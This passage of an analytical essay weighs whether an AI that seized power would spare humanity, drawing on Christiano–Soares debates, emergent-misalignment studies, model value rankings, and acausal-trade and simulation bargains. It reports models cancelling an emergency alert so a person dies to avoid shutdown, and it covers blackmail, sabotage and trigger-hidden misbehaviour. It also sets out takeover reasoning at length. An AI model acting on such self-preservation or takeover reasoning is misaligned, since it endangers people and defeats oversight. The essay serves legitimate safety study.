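He also doubted that humans have the kind of care Christiano described. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping the fish develop into beings that understood friendship. Similarly, he thought humans who met a young alien civilisation would be more likely to teach the aliens about friendship than to give them what they already wanted.

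This problem is separate from how many resources human survival would take. Suppose an AI sets aside a millionth of its resources for humans, far more than they would need. It values the present population at 1 and a population of redesigned, more agreeable humans at 2. If it has to choose between them, it will replace the present population, and it would do the same with a budget a thousand times larger. It might keep both, but only if it also values the present population separately. Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans who set out to preserve the environment might similarly change it deeply to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that treated humans this way would end up with a facsimile of humanity.

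Christiano thought this misrepresented how people help others, because most people try something else if the creatures they are trying to help hate the idea. He accepted that some utilitarians might force a change that the creatures regarded as no better than murder, but he considered this unusual. He imagined a weaker species discussing whether humans were about to kill them all. He thought they would have good reason to hope that humans, who would gain nothing by killing them and cared about them a tiny bit, would leave them a trillionth of the universe and let them get on with their lives.

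Soares replied that people might never object, even if the steps they agreed to led somewhere they would have rejected at the start. For example, a man might ask an AI to take away his grief, then his anxiety, then his boredom, and be delighted each time. After a hundred such changes, nothing of him might be left. Soares compared this to letting teenagers permanently commit themselves to whatever philosophy they currently held.

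Christiano answered that an AI can avoid killing people without a perfect theory of what they want. Respecting someone usually includes respecting their independence. Another commenter added that anyone worried about ruining an alien species could leave it alone.

Christiano has the stronger argument if the question is only whether people survive, because an AI's clumsy attempt to help will often leave them alive. But his reply doesn't fully address the possibility that the AI would redesign humans. It would consult people before changing them only if it cared about their consent, and not just about having something like humans in the world.

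### Where the two of them moved

By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards the view that a randomly chosen unfriendly AI would keep existing humans and warp them "in some direction it prefers, rather than killing them". He thought the way drives develop might often produce preferences about existing creatures. In his view, this argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in 1,000, but he had not decided how much higher to go. Earlier, he had said he was unsure whether he would put more than 90% on people simply ending up dead.

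He also became somewhat more willing to mention that an AI might save people's brains and run them later. He had left this out when he told audiences that everyone would die, because most people he met would call that death too. He now thought the omission was potentially misleading and considered adding a footnote. Christiano agreed that the distinction was important if the AI would give up only a trillionth of its resources. If it would give up a billionth, he didn't think people's bodies had to die at all.

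Christiano changed his position less. He kept his estimate of a roughly 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. That estimate had never depended mainly on the AI being indifferent to human survival.

Soares's change of mind may have little effect on a forecast of extinction, because under Greenblatt's definition, an AI that warped everyone into extremely different people without their consent would have caused extinction, even if 8 billion bodies were still alive.

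### The 2025 version of Soares's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would acquire preferences from every idea in its training data. Humans do seem to become attached to all sorts of ideas, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is a human peculiarity, perhaps connected with peer pressure and tribal life.

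They expect that even if an AI came to care about "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would distort this one. They also argue that partly humanlike values are not the same as a full set of human values with a low weight. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same perfect day forever.

They list several ways an AI could care about people and still produce a bad result. The last column of this table uses the usual meaning of survival and, where it matters, Greenblatt's definition of death.

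| What the AI does | What happens | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants every wish, with no safeguards | Someone wishes for the end of humanity | No |
| Keeps people apart and gives each of them limited wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives | Mostly, though some may change so much that they count as dead |
| Builds a small world that satisfies cruel desires as well as kind ones | Pain and cruelty fill the world | Yes |
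| Governs by the values of the 2020s for ever | People can't act on anything they learn later | Yes |
| Steers human development towards its own strange tastes | People become something twisted | Physically, but they may count as dead |
| Treats nearly all forms of life as people | It builds a paradise for nematode worms | Unclear |
| Digitises everyone and leaves them in a simulated world | The first to master that world rule it permanently | Only as uploads, which count as dead if they object |

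Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and they expect that events would never start down this path. The list is good support for their claim that few kinds of care lead to a wonderful future, but much weaker support for the claim that everyone dies, since only the first example definitely ends in extinction and people clearly survive in at least two. An AI that cared in a randomly chosen way might therefore be quite likely to leave people alive in conditions they would hate.

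Greenblatt discussed the same question with readers of his 2025 essay. He asked them to imagine that humans met aliens who wanted to stay on their planet and not be replaced with computers. He doubted that humans would do anything to them that the aliens would consider as bad as death. He accepted that respecting the wishes of existing creatures is a narrow target, but he thought that humans hit it to some extent and that an AI was reasonably likely to do so too, even if its developers made no special effort. Soares replied that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that the people now alive would probably not be what best satisfied those preferences.

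One reader changed Greenblatt's example to a species whose conventional morality holds that everyone, including children, should be turned into paperclips, and predicted that many humans would demand a violent intervention. This suggests that people respect the wishes of others only up to a point, and an AI might find some human customs as disturbing as humans would find that one.

### Leaving people alone

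Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the 2023 discussion, thought the simplest form of pseudokindness was strict non-intervention. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give that system some computing power and let it run indefinitely. It would not have to work out what anyone wanted, so it could avoid many of the mistakes that worried Soares.

Nesov connected this with research on "boundaries" or "membranes", an attempt to describe which outside influences can reach a person or society without corrupting it. An AI that respected a boundary would offer people acceptable options without manipulating them. He thought it was misleading to talk about preferences here, because that encourages an AI to keep intervening as long as it can improve anything.

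But people can ruin a closed world by themselves. Nesov pointed out that the danger from AI arose on Earth, not in outer space. The digitised people in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are left alone and end up under a permanent dictatorship. An AI would also have a strong reason to interfere at least once, to stop humans from building a rival. Nesov described the closed system as a computation, so most people would first have to be uploaded. An AI that left people in their bodies would still have to keep its own industry from making the planet uninhabitable.

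### Humans among countless possible beneficiaries

An AI with a little kindness might direct it toward beings other than humans. One commenter thought earlier AI models might have as good a claim to it as humans, and imagined a future model, GPT-100, explaining why it would not preserve the Earth. In this scenario, GPT-100 argues that humans did not set Africa aside for its remaining wild primates, and kept only some land of little value for national parks. It adds that if it ever wanted humans for research, it could simulate them with far fewer resources.

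Several people replied that an AI is much more likely to care about humans than about a randomly chosen species or cause. Humans built the first AIs, which makes them unusual from the AI's point of view. They also already exist, so an AI that takes over the Earth has to decide what happens to them, whereas it may never think about most of the other things it could create or help. This doesn't guarantee that it will decide in their favour.

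Humans might also survive if an AI split its kindness among many causes. If it set aside a millionth of its resources for kindness and divided that equally among a million causes, each would get a trillionth of its resources, which is about what Greenblatt thinks it would take to keep people as uploads. With a billion causes, each would get only a thousandth of that. An AI that ranked the causes and spent everything on the best one would give humans nothing unless helping them ranked first.

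### Concerns too small to act on

Whether people live could depend on what "caring slightly" means. An AI might devote a small share of its resources to humans, or it might like them a little and still prefer an extra galaxy every time it had to choose. A reader of Greenblatt's essay illustrated the second case with a supermarket shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. Unless she wants some variety, she buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of her money on apples.

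Another reader's comment on the essay at Redwood Research described an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use. Killing 8 billion people would cancel out the gain from 8 million stars. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to spare them. But on Ord's figures, a year's delay puts about three galaxies, or roughly 300 billion stars, out of reach. At that rate, the AI would lose 8 million stars in about 14 minutes, so it would not accept a delay of a month.

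Greenblatt means something stronger by slight care. The AI he has in mind would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however rich it became. An AI willing to give up a billionth would accept a delay of about five years. He thinks this is a natural way to care, because even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader who had compared humans to apples thought it was natural for humans but not for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which teaches a system to get the highest score it can. This disagreement matters a great deal because an AI could sincerely prefer that people survive and still kill them all to gain a few more stars.

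Even an AI that cared enough in Greenblatt's sense might neglect to act on that concern, as people and organisations often do with very minor wishes. A company might gladly spend $10 to save a rare beetle on a building site, but nobody there has the job of finding out about the beetle.

Another commenter argued that even considering how much sunlight to leave for humans would take more computing than the result was worth to the AI. This seems unlikely in the long run. A trillionth of the power in the galaxies an AI could eventually reach equals the output of about 100 million Suns, which would support a great deal of computing about one planet. The argument is more reasonable for the first months after a takeover, when the AI has few resources and must start protecting people before its industry kills them.

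Neglect is also more likely if saving people takes many separate decisions. If an AI had a 90% chance of choosing to protect them each time, the chance that it would do so all 50 times in a series of 50 decisions would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. It could avoid this by making the decision once and giving a copy of itself the job of looking after humanity.

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85%, but this includes the hope of reward from outsiders, such as aliens. In a reply to a reader, he put the chance that an AI would be kind enough to have such a motive without any reward at roughly 50%. If the two motives were independent, the hope of reward would need about a 70% chance of being sufficient to reach his total, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85.

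The reader who proposed the AI with 1,000 units for each star gave only about a 1% chance that training would make an AI care about humans in a way that kept them alive. This reader thought so many things would have to go right that developers who managed it would also have built an AI that didn't take over. But refraining from takeover probably demands much more of an AI than sparing people afterwards. An AI could want nearly the whole universe for itself, ignore every instruction from its developers, and still prefer not to kill anyone. Christiano also points out that an AI might end up slightly kind even if nobody succeeds at making it kind, since humans evolved to be kind without any deliberate effort.

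## What tests of current AI models show about care and hostility

An AI that had taken over might care slightly about people, be indifferent to them, or want them dead. Sparing humanity would take few resources, but that would not protect people from a hostile AI, which would give something up to make sure they died. Nobody can test an AI that rules the world, but researchers have trained existing models to misbehave, asked them to rank human lives, and put them in fictional emergencies.

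### How an AI could come to want people dead

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that an AI might acquire strong preferences about humans because they are so prominent in its training. For example, a model rewarded whenever users approve of its answers might come to want approval for its own sake, and after a takeover it might rewire people's brains to approve of everything. Greenblatt would count this as killing them, even though the AI hated nobody. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them, though he thinks this would probably lead to something worse than death.

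Greenblatt expects hostility to cause only a small fraction of deaths. He thinks an AI that reflected on its aims would probably want something less specific than to treat the people now alive in a particular way. The AI in the example could build billions of simple minds that approved of it, and then it would have no use for existing humans. That could remove a motive for killing them, but it would make the AI indifferent rather than kind, and an indifferent AI would probably still kill people as a side effect of its industry.

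The same argument could count against slight care, which is also a preference about the people now alive. But care for whatever creatures already exist is a fairly general principle that happens to include humans, while a wish to harm humans singles out one species.

Levin takes irrational hostility more seriously because he sees confused or malicious personas (characters that a model acts out) in current systems. He imagines a superintelligence that deliberately kills everyone after a physics experiment upsets its whole understanding of the world. Such an AI might reflect and change its mind too late, because a single episode would be enough for it to release a pathogen and it could not bring anyone back.

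The danger of these episodes would depend partly on how many copies of the AI had them at once. If one copy in 10,000 were in a malicious state at any given time, a million copies would include 100 malicious ones. Those 100 could be enough to kill billions if a single copy could release a pathogen, but probably not if the attack needed help from the other 999,900.

### Malicious answers after narrow training

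The best evidence for malicious personas comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned models (trained them further on specialised examples) to write code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice on other subjects, and some of their answers said that AI should enslave humans. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

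These percentages include bad advice and deception, so they don't estimate how often a model wants people dead. They also depend on the questions asked. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but varied from one question to another.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that most of the broad misalignment then disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it. One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about what kind of person would write them. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways, but a teacher who writes the same code for a class probably isn't.

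The 2026 paper looked for this character inside a model. It identified a pattern of internal activity that was present before fine-tuning and common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Without intervention, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When the experimenters removed the pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to zero. Adding the pattern to a model that had not had the bad training made it give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the training strengthened a character the model had already learned.

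Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, similarly found that in four models the bad training strengthened internal features connected with sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people ask a model to play to get it to break its rules. Strengthening single features in a well-behaved model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in a misaligned model brought its behaviour almost back to normal.

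Fine-tuning on documents written by humans did not reliably cause the problem, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Training a model on text about villains may therefore be less dangerous than training it to answer questions in a villain's voice.

These experiments support Levin's claim that a malicious persona is easy to bring out. But they also suggest that it is easy to suppress, at least when researchers can change the model's internals, which makes it look less like a settled hatred of humans. After a takeover, people would not be able to make such changes.

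Asking a model whether it means people harm is an unreliable test. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on six kinds of harmful data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Among the versions that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned, while others identified themselves as aligned AI systems.

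AI agents can seriously misbehave without malice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how an automated test scored them.

### How models rank human lives

Another way to look for care or hostility is to ask a model to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and asked which they would prefer, repeating each question with the options in both orders. They then gave every outcome o an average score μ(o) and a spread σ(o) that best fitted the choices. The probability of choosing x over y is

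P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores 1 point more than y and both have a spread of 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. The larger models were quite consistent. The biggest ones preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three.

To compare human lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's scores for different numbers of people:

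U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people, and a and b depend on which people they are. An exchange rate is how many people in one group have the same score as a given number in another. GPT-4o treated about ten lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan. It also ranked its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of certain humans. When asked directly, the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

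These rankings are disturbing, but they are not evidence of hostility. A model that would give up ten Americans to save one Japanese person still prefers that Americans live. In one list in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a DeepSeek model scored saving 60 humans highest, then saving 60 giraffes, then saving one human. Taken at face value, these choices show some care for people, although the priorities are strange.

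However, nobody has shown that the curve still fits when the choice is about nearly all of humanity, so it would be a mistake to extend it to a takeover. If it did fit, every tenfold increase in survivors would be equally valuable, because the curve is logarithmic. The difference between 800 million survivors and 8 billion would be worth no more than the difference between one survivor and ten. An AI with exactly these values would care much more about preventing extinction than about preventing most deaths.

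Mazeika and colleagues also measured impatience, which affects how much an AI would lose by delaying its expansion to spare people. They offered models $1,000 immediately or a different sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a delay matters less the further away the reward already is. In a simple version of the curve, a reward delayed by t years keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value. If k is 0.1, delaying a reward by another month when it is already a million years away reduces its value by about one part in 12 million. An AI that wanted distant galaxies and discounted this way would lose little by sparing people. But choices between sums of money over five years are very weak evidence of how an AI would treat galaxies.

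The exchange rates also change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The ranking of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. For the least stable tenth of pairs, it was more than 20 times the smallest on average.

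The ranking of human lives was among the less stable results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven world regions. When it was writing a video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other three settings it did so for none. These results show that a single ratio describes a model's values poorly, but they do not show how far GPT-4o's ten-to-one ratio would move, because Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates differently from Mazeika's team.

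A model's ranking of outcomes may also have little influence on how hard it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, judges compared 8,400 pairs of work without knowing which piece was linked to an outcome the model had ranked high and which to one it had ranked low. They called more than half of the pairs ties, and the work for the preferred outcome was not clearly better overall. Weak preferences do not easily explain this result, because the scores of the two outcomes were usually far apart.

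Mazeika's team did find a link between rankings and open-ended choices. When they asked questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. So a model might follow its ranking when it has to choose, but make no extra effort for the outcomes it prefers. The choice probably matters more than the effort for human survival after a takeover, because an AI with complete power could easily protect people if it decided to.

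### When saving a person means being shut down

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested whether models would let someone die to protect themselves or their goals. In the scenario, an executive who plans to shut down the model is trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen. An automatic alarm has alerted the emergency services, and the model can cancel the alert. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who called the scenario "particularly contrived". LawAI, an AI and law research institute, drew the stronger conclusion that current models have almost no firm limits when they are trying to preserve themselves or achieve a goal.

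The result is weak evidence of hostility, because the executive's death was useful to the model. It is better evidence that another goal can outweigh a model's concern for one person's life. This matters most for a weak AI that is still trying to seize power. A model that cancelled the alarm to avoid being shut down might still spare people once its power was secure.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation of a similar conflict between two AI agents running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions called the situation a game. Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The averages and standard deviations match six trials per condition, so GPT-4o apparently attacked five times in the first condition and once in the second. The results show how much behaviour can vary between models and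 instructions, but the possible victims were not people.

Anthropic later investigated why its models had behaved badly in the 2025 study. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When Claude had to act on its own, it treated the instructions as the start of a dramatic story and acted like an AI character in one. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This partly supports Levin's view that bad behaviour comes from a persona, although the persona here was a scheming machine from fiction that did not necessarily want people dead.

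Anthropic reduced this behaviour with more training. On three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of chats, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well.

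Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 0% on these tests. But the three scenarios did not include the trapped executive, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out other situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. The models in their main experiments had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the 2025 study. Later models might have learned about the scenarios from the internet, which would make a good score less convincing.

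### Whether care survives further training

Christiano's case for slight care assumes that training would not usually remove it unless caring made an AI worse at its tasks. The best evidence that trained-in care can last comes from Anthropic, where Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the values they wanted Claude to have, then continued with reinforcement learning. The improvement lasted and grew. But the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not test what happens when kindness lowers the model's score.

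Research on compassion for animals comes closer to this question, because training a model to be useful to people does little to preserve its concern for animals. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that later training weakened compassion that researchers had deliberately taught a model, and that the loss depended on the subject of the later training. Developers might do more to preserve concern for humans than for animals, so the result does not apply directly to humans. But it shows that a model can lose some of its concern for weaker creatures even if nobody is trying to remove it.

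How long a model's concern for people lasts may depend on when the model learned it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in initial training is much more durable. If so, concern that a model picked up from human writing might outlast concern that its developers added later. But models also seem to learn malicious personas in initial training, and those might be equally durable.

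Later training can also hide bad behaviour without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment on models that misbehaved only when certain words or contexts appeared. After further training on harmless data, the models looked safe in general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad examples. A developer who saw only the general tests might think the malicious persona was gone.

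### From current models to an AI in power

None of these experiments tested whether a model would give up a billionth of everything it could ever have to keep humanity alive, which is the choice that matters most if an AI cares only slightly about people. Researchers could ask a model this, but its answer would be about an imaginary future and may not show what it would do in a real one. A model that treats an emergency as fiction might behave better if it knew that a real person would die. A model might also behave well only because its developers could retrain it, and stop once they no longer could.

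The experiments also cannot show what an AI would want after the long reflection Greenblatt has in mind. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed, which suggests that an AI might try to protect the values it had when it took over. But an AI that refused to let anyone else change its values could still change its own mind, and Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that current models actively resist having their values changed.

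The results are most relevant to an early takeover by systems not very different from today's, the kind of takeover Christiano warned about in 2026. Such systems might still adopt malicious personas, and might kill people to protect a goal, before their long-term goals were settled. A far more capable AI might have lost these tendencies, or might have kept them and also have the power to kill everyone.

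## Payment from aliens, other civilisations and simulators

An AI that cared nothing about people might still keep them alive if it expected a reward for doing so. The reward could come from aliens the AI meets as it spreads through space. It could also come from a distant civilisation that never meets the AI but correctly predicts what it will do, which is called acausal trade. Or the AI might suspect that it is in a simulation run by a civilisation that rewards AIs for mercy. Greenblatt's 85% estimate that an AI would have some motive to spare people depends partly on such rewards.

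### Selling people to aliens

Soares thinks a sale to aliens is more likely than the other two arrangements. The AI would scan people's brains during or after the takeover and store the scans. Millions of years later it might meet aliens who felt sorry for humanity, and they might give it some matter or energy for the scans.

Possible payment from aliens is a poor reason for an AI to keep people alive rather than store scans of them, because the wait would be so long. David Matolcsi started the most detailed debate on this subject with his 2024 post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He thinks the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would already have reached Earth. If they and the AI set out at about the same time and travelled at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million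 years. Storing scans for that long would take almost no resources, while a living population would need a habitable planet or a shelter the whole time. Aliens might pay more for living people, but the AI would have to predict that preference long before meeting them.

An AI could also sell the same scan to many buyers. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt estimated that running people's uploads decently would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of all resources, so a single benevolent buyer could easily do it. But that buyer could not stop others from getting copies and using them for something else. Soares expected few of the bidders to be friendly to humanity and thought the result would more likely be weird than nice.

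### Deals between parties who never meet

The two sides of an acausal trade cannot affect each other, which makes such a trade sound impossible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in which a person seems able to write on a whiteboard light years away, because an exact copy of her is standing in front of it and writes whatever she decides to write. Soares argues in *notes on can you control the past* that this seems like magic only because people frame the situation wrongly. Nothing travels between the two rooms, but the same reasoning takes place in both, so it has the same result.

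An AI and a distant civilisation might each be able to work out what the other would do, even though they are not copies of each other. Suppose a civilisation decides to build some of what an AI wants, but only if it predicts that the AI will spare the species that created it. If the AI predicts this policy, it has a reason to spare its creators, even though the two never communicate.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds is a version that doesn't require anyone to predict a particular partner. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains many agents who reason in similar ways and want different things. When one of them decides to help the others at a small sacrifice, that is evidence that the others are making the same decision. An AI that reasoned like this would spare people if

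(q₁ − q₀) × B > c

Here c is the share of its resources that the AI gives up by sparing humans, and B is what it gains if the distant agents are generous. The probability that they are generous is q₁ if the AI shows mercy and q₀ if it does not. If c is a billionth and B is a millionth, the AI's mercy has to raise that probability by only 0.1 percentage points. But an AI produced by training might reason very differently from a species that evolved, and then its choice would be hardly any evidence about what the distant agents will do. The distant agents would also have to care about the survival of creatures like humans, and not prefer some other favour.

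Both ideas depend on how the AI makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action will cause, so it would ignore benefactors it can't affect. Under other theories, an agent also considers what its choice reveals about similar agents, or how others' predictions depend on its way of reasoning.

Some people concluded that a superintelligence with one of these more sophisticated theories would cooperate with the humans who built it. Soares argued against this in a 2022 essay. Such an AI cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants, and that requires a partner whose behaviour depends on the AI's. If a company can't tell an honest AI from a treacherous one and releases both, the AI gains nothing by being honest. Soares thinks people who understood an AI's mind well enough to make a real bargain could probably build a friendly one instead. Any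 payment would therefore have to come from someone much better than present-day humans at predicting AI.

### Matolcsi's proposal

Matolcsi suggests that humans who succeed in controlling AI could be that someone. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, but Matolcsi sets it out in more detail:

1. Humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, and the two of them settle a large part of the universe.
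2. They spend a small share of their resources on simulating many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over its world. If computers can't manage this, humanity can use real planets surrounded by fake stars.
3. In some simulations, a misaligned AI takes over. It passes the test if it prevents other dangerous AIs, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and rewrites its own code so that they can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
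4. The simulators then reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails the test gets, at best, a computer to run on.
5. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to pass the test as well.

Once it has rewritten its code, the AI is free to conquer everything else. Even if it later becomes convinced that its world is real, it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

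Let p be the AI's credence that it is in such a simulation, R the reward for mercy, and c the cost of mercy in the real world. If an AI that fails the test gets nothing it values, then showing mercy is worthwhile when

pR > (1 − p)c

In Matolcsi's simplest example, an AI that spares humanity gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If p is the probability that its world is simulated, the AI expects to gain more than it loses when 10p > 1 − p, so p has to be greater than 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi thinks p would be above 50%, because simulated worlds would outnumber real ones.

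One planet is too low a price, however, because sparing people could also delay the AI's expansion. With a cost of a billionth of the AI's resources (c = 10⁻⁹) and a credence of one in a thousand (p = 10⁻³), the reward has to be at least

R > (0.999 / 0.001) × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is thousands of galaxies, about a millionth of everything the AI could otherwise have had. Matolcsi accepts that the reward might have to be much larger than ten planets. If aliens are expanding towards the AI, a year's delay could make it lose as much as one part in 100 million, and he thinks successful humans could give it more than that.

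Matolcsi hoped for a better bargain with an AI that wanted only to survive. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that served humans and protected the old AI. If it merely spared people, it would have a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, at most 25%. Several commenters pointed out that other simulators could make competing offers to the same AI, and he agreed that this part of the plan would probably fail.

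### Whether the survivors could afford it

It might seem that simulators could make p as high as they liked by running more simulations. This doesn't help if they have a fixed budget. Suppose a share s of similar worlds succeed in controlling AI, and each of them runs N simulations with a reward of R. For every s × N simulated takeovers there are 1 − s real ones, so p = sN / (sN + 1 − s). Putting this into the inequality gives

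s × NR > (1 − s) × c

Only the total payment, NR, matters. A thousand simulations with a reward of one galaxy each are worth the same to the AI as one simulation with a reward of a thousand galaxies. Soares likewise said that the number of simulations was irrelevant to the argument. Matolcsi agreed about AIs that maximise expected value, but thought others might be swayed more by the likelihood of being in a simulation.

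The next table applies the inequality to two ways of sparing people, using Greenblatt's upper estimate of a billionth for keeping Earth habitable and his rough estimate of a trillionth for uploads. It assumes that every civilisation can reach about the same amount of space.

| Share of similar worlds that control AI | Share of its resources each must pay for a living Earth | Share it must pay for uploads |
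|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 billionths | 9 trillionths |
| 1 in 100 | 1 ten-millionth | 1 ten-billionth |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 millionth |
| 1 in 10 billion | More than it has | 1% |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | More than it has | More than it has |

Greenblatt suggested in the comments that evolved life might control 1% of all resources and be willing to devote a millionth of its share to saving other species from AI. That is one part in 100 million of all resources, about ten times what keeping life on Earth alive would require.

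Soares thought successful worlds might be far rarer. He used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A 20% estimate of humanity's chance of controlling AI can reflect uncertainty about how hard the problem is, rather than success in 20% of the branches. If the problem is very hard, humanity might fail in nearly all of them. Soares calculated that if success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the surviving branches could not buy the others a single star. The last row of the table shows this case.

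Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that Soares could hardly believe this and still think AI safety work worthwhile. Suppose his whole career lowers the risk of takeover by one in 10 billion. Whether he was born probably depended on quantum chance, so a small amount of luck a few decades ago could change the outcome in at least one branch in 10 billion. Even one extra week of his work, which he might gain by not catching a cold, would change the outcome in about one branch in 10 trillion. Both fractions are vastly larger than one in 2⁷⁵. Soares said he had been thinking of people who could already hear the AI's factories coming. He agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they began 50 years earlier.

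This reply answers the most extreme version of the objection but doesn't show that the survivors could pay. If only one branch in 10 billion succeeded, the survivors could pay for uploads but not for a living Earth. Matolcsi's better answer is that any civilisation similar enough to have the same idea could pay, including one whose history separated from ours 200 years ago.

An AI that had only just taken over might also not know how many worlds like its own survive. Suppose it thought there was a 1% chance that half of them survive and a 99% chance that practically none do. Sparing people would still be worthwhile for the AI if each surviving world gave about 200 billionths of its resources in return. One commenter thought that to pass Matolcsi's test, an AI would presumably have to commit itself before gathering evidence that could settle how many worlds survive.

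### An insurance pool of civilisations

Greenblatt extended the argument to alien species with an example of three planets. Each has an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover, and their inhabitants agree that any planet that avoids one will pay the AIs on the others to spare people. The agreement lowers the inhabitants' chance of dying from 50% to 12.5% (0.5³), because they die only if AIs take over all three planets.

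Soares answered that careful civilisations would not join a pool with reckless ones, just as nobody would share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already had a large tumour. Greenblatt replied that the agreement makes sense for civilisations that don't yet know whether they are reckless, as a child might join before deciding whether to smoke. Soares thought the agreement would fail once anyone examined it, because a competent civilisation could find out how competent it was and get a better deal elsewhere.

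They also disagreed about how often civilisations would fail together. Greenblatt put humanity's chance of AI takeover at around 35%. He guessed that even if preventing takeover were as hard as in the worst tenth of cases, 30% of civilisations in a similar position would succeed. He had not thought about this figure very carefully, but the pool would still work if the true figure were 0.1%, in which case each surviving civilisation would have to contribute about a millionth of its resources.

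### Whether they would choose to pay

A civilisation with the resources to pay might prefer to spend them on something else. Giving up several planets so that people in another world can keep one is a bad trade for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible. Soares guessed that survivors would get more value from enjoying their own universe.

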